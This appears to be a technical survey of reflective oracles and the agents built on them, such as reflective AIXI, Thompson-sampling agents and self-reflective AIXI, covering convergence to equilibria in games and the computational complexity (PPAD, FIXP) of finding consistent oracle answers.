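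When a game has several equilibria, the oracle determines which one the agents play. In an example that is not from the paper, two drivers each choose a side of the road, and both get utility 1 if they choose the same side. By the formula above, E₁ outputs 1 with probability x₂ and E₂ with probability x₁. The consistent solutions are x₁ = x₂ = 0, x₁ = x₂ = 1 and x₁ = x₂ = ½. If the oracle gives the last solution, the drivers collide half the time, even though both are perfectly rational by this definition. Game theorists have long asked how players come to expect the same equilibrium. Here they do so by assumption, because they share an oracle that already fixes the equilibrium.

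### An agent that learns its environment

A learning agent faces a long series of decisions in an unknown environment. At each step it takes an action and receives a percept, made up of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It maximises the expected sum of future rewards, with discount weights that make later rewards count for less and keep the sum finite. An environment gives the probability of each possible next percept, given the history and the latest action.

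Leike and colleagues take as hypotheses all the environments that probabilistic machines with a given reflective oracle can produce, after completion. This class includes every computable environment, as well as environments that contain other agents with the same oracle, since those agents are programs too. Completion makes the class easy to list because every program, even one that stalls, yields a proper environment. By the diagonal argument, no algorithm can list exactly the computable environments.

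The agent starts with a prior weight w(ν) for each environment ν and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. After a history h, its probability for the next percept e is a weighted average over all environments:

Σ w(ν) · ν(h)/ξ(h) · ν(e|h),

where ν(h) is the probability that ν gave to the percepts so far, given the agent's actions, and ξ(h) is the probability that the whole mixture gave to them. For the agent to have a place in its own hypothesis class, some machine with the oracle must produce this mixture.

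If the weights are estimable and add up to 1, dividing by ξ(h) is straightforward. But the usual weights in Solomonoff induction, which favour short programs, can only be approximated from below, and so can ξ(h). Dividing by an estimate that is too low gives a result that is too high, so the quotient may rise and fall as the estimates improve. Leike and colleagues avoid this by replacing ξ(h) with the completed probability that the oracle assigns to the mixture machine itself. Wyeth and colleagues spell out the same construction for mixtures of strategies. A machine Q obtains its own source code and finds its own completed probability for h by binary search. The computation is not circular, because the search queries the oracle about Q without running Q, and h is shorter than the history whose probability Q is computing.

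Write Q̄ for the completion of Q. Completion never lowers a probability, so

Q̄(he) = Q̄(h) · Q̄(e|h) ≥ Q̄(h) · Σ w(ν) · ν(h)/Q̄(h) · ν(e|h) = Σ w(ν) · ν(he).

The completed mixture thus gives every history at least w(ν) times the probability that environment ν gives it. If the true environment has weight 1/1000, the mixture's total log loss exceeds the true environment's by at most log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits, however long the history becomes. The agent's estimate of the reward from its current policy therefore converges to the truth, but there is no comparable guarantee for policies it doesn't follow.

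The agent can also find the value of each action to any precision. It computes the best achievable reward over the next m steps, and the discount weights limit how much all later steps can add. But better estimates can't establish that two actions have exactly the same value. Leike and colleagues therefore reuse the construction for a single decision. A machine outputs 1 with probability (V(α) − V(β) + 1)/2, where V(α) and V(β) are the values of the actions α and β. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above or below ½ and acts on the answer. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* stated in 2015 that this agent, reflective AIXI, is optimal for its mixture, and Leike and colleagues later proved it. A deterministic optimal policy also always exists, but a machine with the oracle typically can't compute it, because the oracle may randomise at ties.

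### Why these agents are limit computable and AIXI is not

Reflective AIXI avoids the two obstacles that Leike and Hutter found for AIXI, which are ties between actions and a definition of reward that conditions on the environment never stopping.

If α and β have exactly the same value, a program that chooses between them by comparing ever better estimates may switch back and forth forever, because the higher estimate can keep changing. With two actions, reflective AIXI's probability of choosing α is the oracle's answer probability for one query, which an ordinary program can write down from the history. If an algorithm can compute the oracle in the limit, its guesses also converge to the agent's action probabilities. At a tie they might converge to 0.37, for example, which is as good as any other probability. Neither the agent nor the algorithm has to detect the tie. The other problem doesn't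 arise, because a completed environment never stops.

Leike and Hutter show that, under their recursive definition of reward, computing an exactly optimal policy for AIXI is at least as hard as solving the halting problem, and that a machine with a halting oracle can compute one in the limit. The reflective agent doesn't contradict these results, because it is optimal for a different mixture of environments. AIXI's mixture includes every environment whose probabilities for whole histories can be approximated from below. The reflective class starts from machines that generate one percept at a time. According to Leike and colleagues, these machines cover only some of AIXI's environments before completion. But the reflective class also includes environments that contain agents as powerful as the reflective agent itself.

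### The grain of truth problem

If every agent knows the others' policies, the result for single moves extends to games that go on forever. Wyeth and colleagues use the recursion theorem to write programs that each play a best response to all the others, and with a reflective oracle these programs always halt. The programs form a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that each plays a best response even after histories that never occur. The problem is harder when the agents have to learn each other's policies.

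In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game forever, know their own payoffs, see all past moves and update their beliefs about each other by Bayes' rule. They proved that the players' behaviour approaches a Nash equilibrium if each player's prior gives positive probability, a "grain of truth", to the strategies the others use. Each of those strategies is a best response to the beliefs of the player using it, so the priors have to cover such best responses too. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about the class.

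Kalai and Lehrer gave a small example based on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round to cooperate or defect. With payoffs chosen here for illustration, each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and the other player earns 0. A grim trigger strategy cooperates until some round t, which may be infinite, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. Each player has a prior over the class of all such strategies. Once either player defects, the opponent is certain to defect from then on, so the best reply is to defect forever as well. A player therefore only has to decide when to defect first, and the best plan is again a grim trigger strategy. Whatever these priors are, the players either cooperate forever or both defect from some round on.

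Leike and colleagues point out that this class loses the property if tit-for-tat is added to it. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. With the payoffs above, suppose that each round counts half as much as the one before, and that a player is sure of facing tit-for-tat. Always cooperating and always defecting each earn a discounted total of 6. Alternating between defection and cooperation earns 5 + 0 + 5/4 + 0 + 5/16 + …, or about 6.67, which is the best possible. The alternating strategy is neither a grim trigger nor tit-for-tat, so it isn't in the class.

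One could keep adding best responses, but for rich classes these may not be computable. A best response to a mixture of all computable strategies is in general not computable, so a Bayesian player usually has to be more powerful than the opponents it considers. Using the class of all strategies doesn't help either, because, as Wyeth and colleagues note, there are uncountably many of them, so it is usually impossible to define a useful prior.

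One class that solves the problem consists of the strategies that machines with a given reflective oracle can compute. It contains every computable strategy, a mixture that dominates the whole class, as Q shows, and the best response to that mixture, as the tie-breaking construction shows. A player can thus assign positive probability to its opponents being Bayesian players with the same abilities, who assign positive probability to that player being one too.

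### Bayesian players in a known repeated game

Leike and colleagues wrote in 2016 that convergence in repeated games follows immediately from Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. Wyeth and colleagues found that the earlier paper had not constructed the required class of strategies, and they supply the construction and the proof. They also correct the claim that the players must know the others are Bayesian. Each player needs only to play a best response and to believe that every opponent's strategy comes from the mixture. Then, with probability 1, the players behave from some time on almost exactly as they would in some ε-Nash equilibrium.

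In Matching Pennies, the only equilibrium of a single round is for both players to choose each action with probability one half. Surprisingly, although a Bayesian player always has a deterministic best response, Wyeth and colleagues show that players who care almost only about the current round approach this mixture. A player who detects a pattern in the opponent's moves exploits it, so patterns can't last. In the long run the two actions become nearly equal in value, and the oracle's random answers determine the choice.

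Several theorems had suggested that no such result was possible. John Nachbar considered repeated games like Matching Pennies, in which no action is always at least as good as the others and it would help to see the opponent's move first. He proved that no class of strategies can have all of the following properties:

- The players learn to predict each other.
- The class remains the same under simple changes to strategies, such as swapping the names of the actions.
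- For every randomising strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic one that only ever takes actions to which the randomising strategy gives more than some fixed probability.
- Each player always has a nearly best response in the class.

The class based on a reflective oracle lacks the third property. Wyeth and colleagues prove this with a strategy, Z, that in round t asks the oracle whether machine t in a list of all machines would now play 1 with probability above ½, and then does the opposite. If machine t is a deterministic strategy, Z is certain to play differently from it in round t, so every deterministic strategy in the class is certain to differ from Z in some round. Z is also on the list, say at number m. In round m it asks about itself and does the opposite, like the liar machine, so it plays each action with probability ½ and can't be deterministic. This argument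 about round m isn't in the paper.

In 2001, Dean Foster and Peyton Young took a different approach, adding a small random real number to each payoff. In Matching Pennies, a rational player randomises only if both actions have exactly the same value. With random payoffs this happens with probability 0, so the players don't randomise. If they learned to predict each other, each would try to exploit the other's deterministic moves, but they can't both succeed. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, so the games they consider can't include arbitrary real payoffs. The oracle also determines how to complete the machines in the mixture that never halt, so it can make the two values exactly equal.

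The reply is correct, but it leaves Foster and Young's theorem standing. If nature really draws the payoffs from a continuous distribution, then with probability 1 no machine with the given oracle can compute them, since there are only countably many such machines. Some other reflective oracle would make the payoffs computable, because every probability measure is computable from some reflective oracle, but the players would need to have that oracle, chosen to fit payoffs drawn at random. (This assessment does not come from the paper.)

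### When the game is unknown

A Bayesian agent that doesn't know the game can fail to learn even though its prior contains a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues give an example in which two agents play Matching Pennies without knowing the rules or that an opponent exists. The first agent repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads, so the first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins one third. Both can be acting optimally given their beliefs, even though the first could win every round by always playing heads and the second could do so by repeating tails, tails, heads.

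The reason is that each has a dogmatic prior, which gives a very high probability to the hypothesis that any departure from the current policy leads to a reward of 0 forever. A simple version, constructed here, gives every environment a twin with nine times its weight. The twin is identical as long as the agent keeps to its policy, but always gives a reward of 0 after the first departure. Since a reward is never above 1, departing is worth at most 0.1 to the agent, while always playing heads earns about 0.33. So the agent never departs. The two environments assign the same probabilities to everything it sees, so the ratio of their weights stays at nine to one. The true environment keeps its positive weight, so the prior has a grain of truth, but the agent never makes the observation that would refute the dogma.

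A prior about opponents in a known game of Matching Pennies can't contain such a dogma. However hostile the opponent, the agent assigns some probability p to the opponent playing heads next, and the better of its two actions wins with the larger of the probabilities p and 1 − p, which is at least one half. The agent can therefore always expect to win at least half the time, so a policy that wins only a third of the rounds can't look optimal once the agent has learned what that policy earns.

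Leike and colleagues obtain convergence in unknown games by replacing the Bayesian choice of actions with Thompson sampling, a method that William Thompson proposed in 1933. The agent repeats two steps:

1. It draws one environment at random, with probabilities equal to its current weights.
2. It follows the optimal policy for that environment for a fixed number of steps, then draws again.

The number of steps is large enough to cover all but a small fraction of the remaining discount weight. If each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, 7 steps cover half of the weight and 44 steps cover 99%. The uncovered fraction shrinks towards 0 over time, so the agent commits for longer and longer periods.

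With the dogmatic prior above, the agent draws an original environment, not a twin, about one time in ten. It then departs from its policy, discovers that no disaster follows and discards the twins. In general, Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal, which means that the expected gap between the best achievable value and the agent's own value shrinks to 0. Each agent treats the others as part of its environment. So if all of them use Thompson sampling with the same oracle, the probability that any given agent is playing an ε-best response converges to 1, for every ε above 0. The agents don't need to know the game, how many others there are, or that there are any. If the oracle is limit-computable, the strategies are too, and they converge in this way in every computable game.

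The guarantee compares the agent only with the best that is still possible after its actual history. If one of the departures had really led to a reward of 0 forever, the best achievable value from then on would also be 0, and the agent would count as optimal. The Bayesian agent avoids such traps but never finds out whether they exist. The agents also do not learn what would happen after moves they never make, so the result is not a subgame perfect equilibrium. The theorem gives no bound on how long convergence takes.

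For Thompson sampling, Wyeth and colleagues' proof requires the prior's weights to be estimable and add up to exactly 1. A draw can fail if they add up to less than 1, as those of the usual simplicity prior do. Leike and colleagues had dismissed this defect as unimportant. It is unclear whether the oracle could correct it, because the weights it completes one by one might no longer add up to 1.

### Agents that predict their own actions

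The agents described so far choose their own actions but don't predict them. In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, which does both. It has one mixture over environments and another over policies, and it learns about its own policy by observing its actions, much as an outsider would. To evaluate an action, it assumes that it will take the action now and that its later actions will follow its predictions of itself. It then takes the action with the highest value. Self-AIXI therefore doesn't need to search through future plans. Wyeth and colleagues compare it to reinforcement learning systems that train a model on the results of a computationally intensive search, then use the model to guide or replace the search.

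Catt and colleagues' convergence results assume that Self-AIXI's own policy is in the class of policies it considers, but they gave no example of such a class. The policies computable with a reflective oracle form one. A machine with the oracle has access to both mixtures and can again use the oracle to break ties, so Self-AIXI's policy belongs to the class. The results also rely on an assumption called "reasonable off-policy", which has not been proven for any pair of classes. Wyeth (2025) argues in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* that making this assumption essentially amounts to assuming the conclusion.

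He illustrates the difficulty with an agent that wants to reach another island and is an excellent swimmer. It would rather stay put than drown, and after jumping in it could still choose to sink. If reaching the island is worth 1, staying 0.6 and drowning 0, AIXI values the jump at 1 because it plans to jump and then swim. A self-predicting agent that gives itself only a 50% chance of swimming values the jump at 0.5, so it stays and never finds out that it would have swum.

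The same caution helps when an agent may not control its future actions. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its hardware and make it misbehave. AIXI plans its future actions instead of predicting them, so it would keep returning to those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. An agent that predicts its actions can learn that it misbehaves there. This is one of the problems of embedded agency, the study of agents that are physically part of their environment (Demski and Garrabrant).

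*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth, 2025) reports that an earlier search by Wyeth and Hutter for a proof that AIXI can't work as an embedded agent produced both positive and negative results. Wyeth's proposal, self-reflective AIXI, drops the separation between agent and environment. It applies Solomonoff induction with a reflective oracle to the whole sequence of actions and percepts. At each step it takes the action a with the highest expected future reward, given that a is the next action in the sequence. Without the oracle, the agent's actions would not be computable, so its hypotheses might not include the sequence it is trying to predict. The oracle puts the agent's policy among its hypotheses, so the ordinary convergence theorems apply to its predictions. If the agent's hardware also has at least some fixed small chance of producing each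 action, whatever the agent selects, then the agent's estimate of each action's value converges to the true value, with later malfunctions taken into account.

Wyeth shows that, with a reflective oracle, a single mixture over the whole sequence and Self-AIXI's two separate mixtures each give every history at least a constant fraction of the probability that the other gives. A machine can combine the two separate mixtures into a joint one or split a joint mixture into its parts. So an agent that starts by assuming it is separate from its environment can learn that it is not, and the reverse.

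Predicting one's own actions also changes what counts as rational among similar agents. The agents of Fallenstein and colleagues follow causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by changing it while holding everything else fixed. In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above, defecting earns such an agent 2 more if its copy cooperates and 1 more if its copy defects. The oracle's answer is therefore always to defect, and each copy earns 1. An evidential agent instead conditions on its own action. If it is sure that its copy will do the same as it does, it expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates.

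*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* builds a general theory on this idea. Its agents have beliefs about whole universes that include themselves, and a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents. A prior that gives more weight to short descriptions therefore makes an agent's own action evidence about what others will do. Given a grain of truth, these agents converge to what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each policy is a best response to the agent's own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others. This can be a cooperative outcome that no Nash equilibrium allows. A reflective oracle therefore doesn't by itself lead agents to a Nash equilibrium, because the outcome also depends on how they evaluate their actions.

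Some basic questions about self-reflective AIXI remain open. An agent that reads its own source code may become nearly certain of its next action, and it must then evaluate the alternatives by conditioning on events it considers almost impossible. Wyeth notes that this never causes division by zero, because the mixture gives every finite history a positive probability, but it is unknown how the agent behaves as those probabilities approach zero. He also stated a theorem that an agent almost certain of its environment and its own policy acts almost optimally. He later marked the theorem as "currently broken", because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take, as in the example of the swimmer. He suggests that a reflective oracle that favours cooperation might repair the result, but he doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

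Wyeth limits his proposal to agents with unbounded computing power, and he no longer believes the theory of AIXI can directly address bounded agents. An agent as powerful as AIXI never has to decide what is worth thinking about, and it has no use for a calculator or a scratchpad.

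## How hard it is to answer even finitely many queries consistently

An agent with limited computing power could try to do without a reflective oracle by working out only the few answers it needs. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that, for suitable finite lists of queries, every Nash equilibrium of a certain game gives consistent answers. The agent could therefore write down the game and run any program that finds equilibria, but no known program finds them quickly in every game.

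### A game that produces oracle answers

The theorem covers a list of n queries (M₁, p₁), …, (Mₙ, pₙ) about machines that halt with probability 1 and output 0 or 1. The machines may query the oracle only about entries on the list, and no machine may make more than B oracle calls in a run, whatever the oracle answers. The liar machine meets these conditions with B = 1, but a machine that repeats its query until it gets a 0 does not, because it can make any number of calls.

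The game has n(2B + 1) players, each with the actions 0 and 1. Every query has one main player, B copy players and B auxiliary players:

- The main player's probability of playing 1 is the oracle's probability xᵢ of answering 1 to query i.
- The copies supply the answers that machines receive. When a machine makes query i for the first time, it gets the move of that query's first copy, the second time the move of the second copy, and so on.
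- The auxiliary players make the copies behave like the main player.

The main player of query i earns pᵢ for playing 0. For playing 1, it earns the probability that Mᵢ outputs 1 when the copies' moves serve as the oracle's answers. (The paper writes this payoff as a polynomial, which has the same expected value when the copies match their originals.) Because players in a Nash equilibrium randomise independently, if every copy plays 1 as often as its original, playing 1 earns on average exactly the probability that Mᵢ outputs 1 with an oracle that answers according to x₁, …, xₙ. The reflective conditions then hold, because the main player must play 1 if this probability is above pᵢ and 0 if it is below, and may randomise only if the two are equal.

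The copies are necessary because a main player must not influence its own payoff through the machine. Suppose the liar machine L read the main player's move. If the player played 1, L would output 0 and the player would earn nothing, while playing 0 would earn ½. The player would therefore always play 0, which is not a consistent answer about L. There must be several copies because repeated oracle calls must give independent answers.

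### Why a copy matches its original

A copy earns 1 if it plays the same action as its auxiliary player, and 0 otherwise. The auxiliary player earns 1 if it plays the same action as the original while the copy plays the other action, and 0 otherwise.

Let q be the original's probability of playing 1, and let r be the copy's. The auxiliary player earns (1 − q)r on average from action 0 and q(1 − r) from action 1, so action 0 earns r − q more on average than action 1.

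- If r > q, the auxiliary player always plays 0. The copy then does best by always playing 0 too, so r = 0, which cannot be above q.
- If r < q, the auxiliary player always plays 1. The copy does the same, so r = 1, which cannot be below q.

Therefore r = q. This argument uses the paper's payoffs but is shorter than its proof. It also proves the theorem's converse, which the paper does not state. Given any consistent answers, if the copies use the same probabilities as their originals and the auxiliary players flip fair coins, no player can gain by changing its strategy. The equilibria therefore give exactly the consistent answers.

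### The liar machine as a three-player game

For L at the threshold ½, n and B are both 1, so the game has three players.

| Player | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Main | ½ for action 0; for action 1, it earns 1 if the copy plays 0, and 0 if the copy plays 1 |
| Copy | 1 if it plays the same action as the auxiliary player, otherwise 0 |
| Auxiliary | 1 if it plays the same action as the main player and the copy does not, otherwise 0 |

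Let x be the main player's probability of playing 1. The copy has the same probability, so action 1 earns the main player 1 − x on average. If x were below ½, action 1 would earn more than ½, and the main player would always play 1, so x would be 1. If x were above ½, action 1 would earn less than ½, and x would be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so x = ½.

The copy also plays 1 with probability ½. It randomises only if both actions give it the same expected payoff, so the auxiliary player must also play 1 with probability ½. The game has no other equilibrium, and the oracle answers 1 about L with probability ½.

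### Answers that are not fractions

Now let K be a machine that makes the same query about itself twice, again with the threshold ½. It outputs 0 if both answers are 1, and 1 otherwise. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, K outputs 1 with probability 1 − x². By the same reasoning as for L, this must equal ½, so x = 1/√2 ≈ 0.7071. The oracle's answer probability is irrational even though the game has only five players and rational payoffs.

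K was constructed for this report, but Nash pointed out in 1951 that a three-player game can have only irrational equilibria. *Efficiently Computing Equilibria in Budget-Aggregation Games* (2025) reports a more extreme case, a four-player game that Orzech and Rinard found in 2025. The game has a single equilibrium, in which none of the probabilities can be written with whole numbers and roots. The paper concludes that no finite algorithm can compute an exact equilibrium in general. That is true if the algorithm has to write the probabilities as fractions or roots. But a program can still identify 1/√2 exactly as the positive solution of 2x² = 1, and compute as many of its digits as needed.

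If every machine on the list makes at most one oracle call per run and flips coins with rational probabilities, some consistent set of answers is rational. This is because each machine's output probability is a linear function of x₁, …, xₙ, so once we fix which answers are 0, which are 1 and which are random, the reflective conditions become linear equations and inequalities. A system of this kind with rational coefficients has a rational solution if it has any solution. Two-player games with rational payoffs always have a rational equilibrium for the same reason.

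### What the translation costs

The translation also works in the other direction, because consistent answers about the machines that compare each player's actions form a Nash equilibrium. So an efficient method for either problem gives an efficient method for the other, as long as the translation can be done efficiently.

The difficulty depends on how the game is written down. A complete payoff table for m players with two actions each has m × 2ᵐ entries. Ten queries with B = 3 give 70 players and about 8 × 10²² entries. But n short programs and the payoff rules for copies and auxiliary players describe the same game completely. The relevant results are therefore mostly about games with compact descriptions, which can be much harder to solve relative to the length of the description.

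Calculating a main player's payoff can also be hard by itself. As an illustration not taken from the literature, let T be a machine that assigns random truth values to the k variables of a logical formula and outputs 1 if the formula is true. At the threshold 2^(−k−1), the oracle must answer 1 if any assignment makes the formula true, and 0 if none does. This is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem (one to which every problem with quickly checkable solutions can be reduced). T makes no oracle calls and its game has only one player, so the difficulty lies entirely in calculating T's output probability. The results about equilibria instead measure how hard it is to make answers consistent with one another when the output probabilities for any given answers are easy to calculate.

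None of this makes reflective oracles computable. Suppose the self-contradicting machine from the uncomputability proof used this method. To find the main player's payoff, the method would have to run the machine, which would start the method again. The machine would never halt, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

### PPAD

Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains why finding an equilibrium can't be NP-complete. NP consists of yes-or-no questions, and the answer to "does this game have a Nash equilibrium?" is always yes. Christos Papadimitriou defined the class PPAD largely to classify search problems like finding an equilibrium, where a solution always exists but may be hard to find.

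The standard PPAD problem involves a network of up to 2ᵏ points joined by arrows. At most one arrow enters each point and at most one leaves it, so the network consists of separate lines and loops. Two small circuits compute the next and previous points from any given point. Given the start of one line, the task is to find the end of that line or either end of any other. The given line must end because the network is finite. Following the arrows will find its end, but may take about 2ᵏ steps. PPAD contains every search problem that can be efficiently translated into this one. A problem in PPAD is PPAD-complete if every other problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it.

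Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium of a four-player game is PPAD-complete. Since the exact probabilities may be irrational, they allowed an exponentially small error. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) recounts how two teams extended the result to three players. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng then proved PPAD-completeness for exact equilibria of two-player games, which many had expected to be easier. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) describes the proof as constructing a game in which every equilibrium simulates the circuits of the network problem gate by gate. Finding an approximate equilibrium of a two-player game remains PPAD-complete even if the permitted error shrinks only as fast as some fixed power of 1/N, where N is the number of actions.

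### FIXP

For exact equilibria with three or more players, Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis introduced another class, FIXP. It contains problems whose solutions are fixed points of functions built from addition, multiplication and taking the larger of two numbers. Finding an exact equilibrium of a three-player game is FIXP-complete. *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium* (2014) notes that no Turing machine can directly output a solution to such a problem, because all the fixed points may be irrational. If the functions may multiply only by constants, the class shrinks to PPAD. The same division applies to oracle queries, since a machine that makes one call per run leads to linear conditions, while K's two calls produce x².

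FIXP is probably much harder than PPAD. According to *Computational Complexity of the Hylland-Zeckhauser Scheme for One-Sided Matching Markets* (2020), it lies between P (problems solvable in polynomial time) and PSPACE (problems solvable with polynomial memory), and is likely closer to PSPACE.

### Approximate answers

An ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by changing its strategy, would be enough for most agents. In the oracle game, the oracle's answers would then be nearly always right when a machine's output probability isn't too close to the threshold. The calculation below is not in the paper.

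Suppose a copy's probability of playing 1 exceeds its original's by d. The auxiliary player would gain at least d by playing 0 instead of 1, so it can play 1 with probability at most ε/d. The copy could then gain at least d − 2ε by always playing 0, so d is at most 3ε. By symmetry, the same bound holds if the copy's probability is lower. So if a machine makes B calls, its output probability in the game is within 3Bε of its true one. If the true probability differs from the threshold by more than δ, and δ is above 3Bε, the main player gives the wrong answer with probability at most ε/(δ − 3Bε). With ε = 0.001, B = 10 and δ = 0.1, this bound is about 1.4%.

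Answers that form an ε-equilibrium may still be far from any exactly consistent ones. For example, suppose a machine outputs a fair coin flip with probability 0.998 and behaves like L at the threshold ½ with probability 0.002. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, the machine outputs 1 with probability 0.501 − 0.002x, so the only exactly consistent value is x = ½. But an oracle that always answers 0 gives an ε-equilibrium with ε = 0.001, because the main player could gain only 0.001 by switching.

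An agent that chooses between two actions of nearly equal value loses almost nothing from this kind of error. Finding probabilities close to an exact equilibrium is much harder. *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (2008) reports that, with three or more players, guaranteeing any constant error below ½ is at least as hard as the square-root-sum problem. That problem is to compare the sum of the square roots of given whole numbers with another given number. Nobody knows a good bound on how many digits this requires when the two are nearly equal.

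### How large an error makes the problem easy

For two players and a fixed ε, some ε-equilibrium uses only about (log N)/ε² actions per player, so an algorithm by Lipton, Markakis and Mehta finds one by trying all the possibilities of that size. Its running time is quasipolynomial, roughly N raised to the power (log N)/ε², which is more than any fixed power of N but far less than 2ᴺ. Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, proved that for some small constant ε no algorithm is substantially faster, assuming that the standard PPAD problem takes nearly exponential time. Golowich (2026), in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, extended this to errors that shrink as the game grows, showing under similar assumptions that even the dependence on 1/ε² is essentially the best possible.

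Polynomial-time algorithms exist for larger errors. Li and Li's *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (October 2026) reduced the guaranteed error for two players from about ⅓ to about 0.3095, with payoffs between 0 and 1. For symmetric games, *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games* (2026) achieves about 0.293. Neither guarantee helps an agent much, since a player could still be missing more than a quarter of the payoff range.

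With more players, even coarser approximations are hard to find. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows, under the same assumption as Rubinstein's result, that for every fixed ε below 1, finding an ε-equilibrium takes at least quasipolynomial time for some fixed number of players.

| Game | Accuracy | Difficulty |
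|---|---|---|
| Two players, payoff table | exact | PPAD-complete |
| Two players, payoff table | small constant ε | quasipolynomial time is enough, and probably necessary |
| Three or more players, payoff table | exponentially small ε | PPAD-complete |
| Three or more players, payoff table | exact | FIXP-complete |
| Many players with two actions, each affected by at most three others | small constant ε | PPAD-hard |

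The last row comes closest to the oracle game. "PPAD-hard" there means at least as hard as every problem in PPAD. Deng and colleagues credit the result to Rubinstein, and a short argument that is not in the literature extends it to oracle queries. Each player has a machine that queries the oracle once about each of the other three, then outputs 1 with probability above ½ exactly when action 1 is better on average. If the oracle's answers are nearly always right, except when the queried machine's probability of outputting 1 is close to ½, every player gets a nearly best action. So for some fixed tolerance, finding even approximately consistent answers is PPAD-hard, although no machine makes more than three queries.

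In an anonymous game, a player's payoff depends only on its own action and on how many others choose each action. *The Complexity of Exact and Approximate Nash Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (2026) proves that finding an exact equilibrium is FIXP-complete with three actions. With two actions, the paper proves that finding an approximate equilibrium with exponentially small error is PPAD-complete, and it leaves open how hard it is to find an exact one.

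### Worst cases and unproved assumptions

These results concern the hardest lists of queries as the lists grow, so little follows from them about any particular short list. For three queries, one can try every combination of answers in steps of 0.01, which is about a million combinations, while for fifty queries there are about 10¹⁰⁰. Even a long list can be easy if its queries can be ordered so that each machine asks only about earlier ones, because one can then answer them in that order without searching for a fixed point. If two agents have exactly opposed interests, as in Matching Pennies, linear programming finds their equilibrium in polynomial time.

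However, the classification covers only finding some equilibrium, and choosing among several can be harder. Many questions about whether a game has an equilibrium with a given property are NP-hard even for two players, according to *Efficiently Computing Equilibria in Budget-Aggregation Games*. Agents that want a good set of consistent answers, such as one in which two drivers reliably choose the same side of the road, may face this harder problem.

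Nobody has proved that PPAD-complete problems require more than polynomial time, and if P equals NP, they do not. They are thought to be hard partly because decades of work have produced no fast algorithm, and partly because cryptographers have derived the hardness of PPAD from assumptions they also use to design secure systems. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (2026) lists several such derivations, including one from 2022 that assumes that learning with errors and repeated squaring are both hard.

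The quasipolynomial lower bounds need stronger assumptions, and a related assumption, the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), was challenged in October 2026. ETH states that 3SAT, a standard form of the satisfiability problem, takes time exponential in the number of variables. OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their AI models had disproved it by finding a slightly faster algorithm. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) accepts the refutation and shows that many lower bounds based on ETH survive in a slightly weaker form under an older hypothesis. According to *Shock, vindication, regret*, a late-October interview in The Standard, the two researchers who proposed ETH and a prominent sceptic were still helping to organise an independent review.

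Rubinstein's bound rests on a separate hypothesis about PPAD. Deng and colleagues note that the new algorithms do not directly contradict this hypothesis, because its original wording already allows for savings of the size claimed. A fast algorithm for 3SAT might still lead to faster algorithms for PPAD, because solutions to PPAD problems are easy to check and one can express the search for them as a satisfiability problem.

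## Oracles that answer only about machines with a time limit

A program can find consistent answers to a finite list of queries, so a reflective oracle becomes computable if only finitely many of its answers matter. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles*, which Diffractor posted in June 2018, meets this condition by requiring correct answers only about machines that finish within a time limit. The most natural time limit fails because machines can raise one another's limits.

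### A limit that machines can raise

One way to set the time limit is to attach a number n to each query and require the oracle to be right about any machine whose running time stays below some polynomial in n, such as n³. The machine making the query chooses n, so it can set a very high limit with a short query. In binary, 2ᵏ takes only k + 1 digits to write.

Diffractor's counterexample starts with an ordinary program A that takes no input and outputs a bit, perhaps after an enormous number of steps. Let Em(A) be a machine that does the following on input n:

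1. It simulates A for n steps. If A finishes, Em(A) outputs A's bit.
2. Otherwise, it asks the oracle whether Em(A) on input 2ⁿ outputs 1 with probability above ½, and it outputs the answer.

Simulating n steps takes time of order n log n, so Em(A) stays within a polynomial limit on every input. Suppose A needs a trillion steps and we run Em(A) on input 10. It queries the oracle about Em(A) on input 1,024, where Em(A) would query it about input 2^1024, a number with 309 digits. The simulation would reach the end of A on that input, so the oracle must be right about it. Em(A) would therefore output the right bit on input 1,024, and so it also does on input 10. Only the run on input 10 takes place, and it is very short.

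The same trick works for every program that outputs a bit, however long it takes. An oracle with this limit would therefore solve the consistent guessing problem, which no algorithm can do. (The post shows that the trick defeats the limit. The link to consistent guessing is an addition.)

### A limit that the first machine sets

In Diffractor's repair, a machine is not allowed to pass on a larger number than it received. An increasing function f sets the limits. If the first machine starts with the number n, then it, the machines it asks about and the machines those ask about must all finish within f(n) steps and keep their queries to f(n) symbols. Em(A) can still ask about itself with a larger input, but if the simulation on that input breaks the limit, the oracle may give any answer.

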